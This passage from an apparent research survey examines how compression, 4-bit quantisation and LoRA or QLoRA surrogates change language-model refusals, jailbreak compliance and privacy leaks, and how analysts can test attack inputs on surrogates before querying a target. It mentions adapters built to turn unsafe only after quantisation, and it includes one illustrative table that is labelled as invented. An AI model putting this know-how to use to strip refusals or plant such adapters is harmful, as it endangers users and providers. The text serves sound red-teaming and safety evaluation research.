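| Largest gap between groups in prediction rates | 0.05 | 2.78 | 16.67 | 0.07 |

Asante and colleagues conclude that compression generally improves adversarial robustness but harms ethics, fairness and protection of details a user mentions in conversation. Compression also made the models less likely to reproduce email addresses from a large collection of real emails. The paper gives the original model's rate as 1.91% in one place and 3.99% in another, but the rate for every compressed version was below 0.8%.

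The robustness result is less encouraging than it looks, because a small drop in accuracy under attack can also come from a model that was already inaccurate. A model that guesses at random loses nothing, while one that falls from 90% to 60% loses 30 points. Asante and colleagues don't list the compressed models' accuracy on ordinary inputs, so readers can't tell which changes reflect better resistance. The SVD model's loss of −3.2 means it did slightly better on the misleading inputs than on the originals, as a model that is mostly guessing might. On sentence inference, six of the nine compressed versions lost more accuracy than the original model.

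Damage to general ability may explain other results too. The moral judgements had only two possible answers, so a score of 13% is far worse than guessing and may mean that the model failed to answer properly. The model may have leaked fewer email addresses because it had become worse at recalling anything exactly.

Asante and colleagues attribute the leaks of private details to lost refusals, but the original model in the table refused only 2.4% of these requests, so lost refusals can't account for a rise of about 51 points in leaks. The mechanism they propose could well occur in a chat model, though. They argue that a model refuses by producing a particular direction in its internal states, and that compression discards part of that direction. Suppose a matrix has four pieces of sizes 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the refusal direction has components of 0.6 along the first and 0.8 along the third.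 Keeping the two largest pieces preserves 80% of the total size but loses 0.8², or 64%, of the refusal direction's squared length.

A LoRA surrogate doesn't lose directions in this way, because the adapter adds to the base matrix and removes nothing from it. The adapter may still weaken refusals through the change it learns. *Decomposed Trust* is therefore poor evidence about whether LoRA surrogates are robust or protect private details. It becomes relevant if the analyst compresses the base model's weights to save memory, or if a provider has compressed the target.

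### 4-bit storage and refusals

Quantisation changes every part of the base model slightly, and recent studies disagree about how this affects refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Eleven of the quantised versions were made with AWQ or GPTQ, 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. In seven of these, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while a measure of answer quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. The largest fall was in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. But Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format popular on personal computers, changed the judged refusal rate by no more than 2.73 points in any of the six models.

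The refusal direction did not help identify the dangerous versions, because its cosine similarity to the original direction stayed above 0.97 in every quantised model where Kadadekar measured it. An analyst who finds the expected direction in a 4-bit surrogate can't conclude that the surrogate still refuses as the model did before quantisation.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested whether the particular rounding errors matter or only their size. It compared 16-bit and 4-bit copies of three chat models on the same prompts. When given the start of a harmful reply, Qwen2.5-3B continued it in 18.0% of cases at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits. Human labels gave a larger but much less certain increase of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Llama-3.2-3B showed no change in that test, but it complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreaks at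 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so the drop in compliance does not simply mean that it became safer. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then built control versions with errors of the same overall size as the rounding error, E = Ŵ − W, where W is the original matrix and Ŵ is the rounded one. The controls used W − E, which reverses every error, or added shuffled or random errors to W. The table shows the change in harmful or compliant answers, in percentage points, on the test where each model had shifted.

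| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Shuffled or random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 4-bit errors reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Reversing the rounding errors shifted compliance in the opposite direction, which suggests that the pattern of rounding determines the direction of the shift. Neither reversed version alone differed significantly from the original, though each differed clearly from the ordinary 4-bit version. The evidence is weaker for Llama, because two of its three shuffled versions also reduced compliance by 6 to 7 points. Halving the real errors in Llama still reduced compliance by 5.8 points but hardly changed the model's ability to predict ordinary text, so a check of general quality could easily miss such a shift.

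These results explain how audits of the same model can disagree if they use different 4-bit formats. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also notes, citing earlier work, that compression can weaken or strengthen refusals. But the main 4-bit format in Kaya's study has evenly spaced levels, unlike NF4, and the study didn't cover the software that QLoRA normally uses. It also tested models quantised without further training. A QLoRA adapter may offset some of the effect on refusals, or it may not, since harmless training data provides little training signal for doing so.

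*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) includes a small comparison that is closer to a QLoRA surrogate. Attacks on a model with an ordinary adapter succeeded 7.33% of the time in full precision and 7.67% with NF4. However, the paper also shows that someone can design an adapter to become unsafe only after quantisation.

### From a 4-bit surrogate to a 16-bit target

Nobody appears to have measured directly how often inputs optimised on a 4-bit model also work on its 16-bit original. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) investigates the related possibility that an input could fail on the full model but succeed on its 4-bit copy.

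Some inputs that succeed on a quantised surrogate will probably fail on a 16-bit version. Kaya found that even 8-bit rounding changed the judged outcome on 3 to 10% of prompts in the test with a started reply, with roughly equal numbers changing in each direction. A search for failures often stops as soon as an input works, so many of the inputs it finds may only just succeed, and small changes to the weights could make them fail. An analyst can measure this loss by running the same inputs on a 16-bit version of the surrogate before querying the target. If the provider serves the target in 4 bits, though, the 16-bit surrogate isn't necessarily the closer match, because the provider's rounding errors may differ from the analyst's.

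The effect of 4-bit storage on memorised training data also needs separate testing. Kadadekar's safety tests didn't cover privacy leaks, and the results from low-rank compression don't carry over, because low-rank compression removes whole directions from a matrix and rounding doesn't.

### Controls that separate the causes

Suppose a rank-16 QLoRA surrogate gives harmful answers to 30% of 400 test prompts. The analyst can change one part of the surrogate's construction at a time and repeat the test. These figures are invented.

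| Control | Harmful answers | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings, three random seeds | 28%, 30%, 32% | Gaps of a few points may be noise |
| Untuned base in 4 bits | 12% | Fine-tuning added most of the failures |
| Rank 128 instead of 16 | 29% | Rank made little difference |
| Same adapter settings on a 16-bit base | 21% | Rounding contributed about 9 points |
| Small surrogate, LoRA and full fine-tuning | 35% and 34% | The training method made little difference at this size |

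Testing the untuned base model shows which failures existed before the surrogate was trained on the target's answers. If the base fails on the same prompts, the finding may still be true of the target, but training on the target's answers didn't reveal it. If only the surrogate fails, the cause may be fine-tuning in general and not the target's answers. For example, after Asante and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 base model on mathematics, the share of immoral acts it labelled "not wrong" under jailbreak instructions rose from 10.2% to 91.8%. The second adapter suggested earlier, trained on the base model's own answers to the same prompts, helps to separate the effect of fine-tuning in general from that of the target's answers.

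When comparing ranks, the analyst should tune the learning rate at each rank, or the result will have the same flaw as Liang and colleagues' rank experiment. If a failure disappears at rank 128, it probably depended on the low rank. If it persists at every rank, LoRA could still be the cause, since Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions at ranks up to 256.

A fully fine-tuned surrogate addresses that possibility. At 16 bytes per weight, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 24 GB, not counting activations, so many analysts can train a small one. They should compare it with a LoRA surrogate built on the same small base, because comparing it with the larger surrogate would change both size and method. The result may not hold for larger models, because in *JudgeStealer* the better method changed with model size.

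The 16-bit control must start from the original base weights, not from 4-bit weights converted back to 16 bits. Attaching the finished adapter to the original base measures the effect of rounding at inference. Training a new adapter on the original base, with the same data and seed, also includes the effect of rounding on what the adapter learned. If attaching the finished adapter changes the failure rate but training a new one doesn't, the finished adapter had probably learned to compensate for the rounding.

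If every condition uses the same prompts, the analyst can count changes in each direction. For Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreaks, Kaya found that 54 of 400 prompts went from compliance to refusal at 4 bits and 13 went the other way, so the failure rate fell by about 10 points. If the counts had been 34 and 33, just as many answers would have changed, but the failure rate would have stayed almost the same.

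Inputs optimised by a search suit the model on which the search ran. Du and colleagues' suffixes from a base model, for example, failed on a version with a defensive adapter. A control that withstands the surrogate's inputs may therefore be just as easy to break with other inputs. To compare how vulnerable two models are, the analyst should run a new search on each with the same number of steps, then test each model on the other's inputs to measure transfer.
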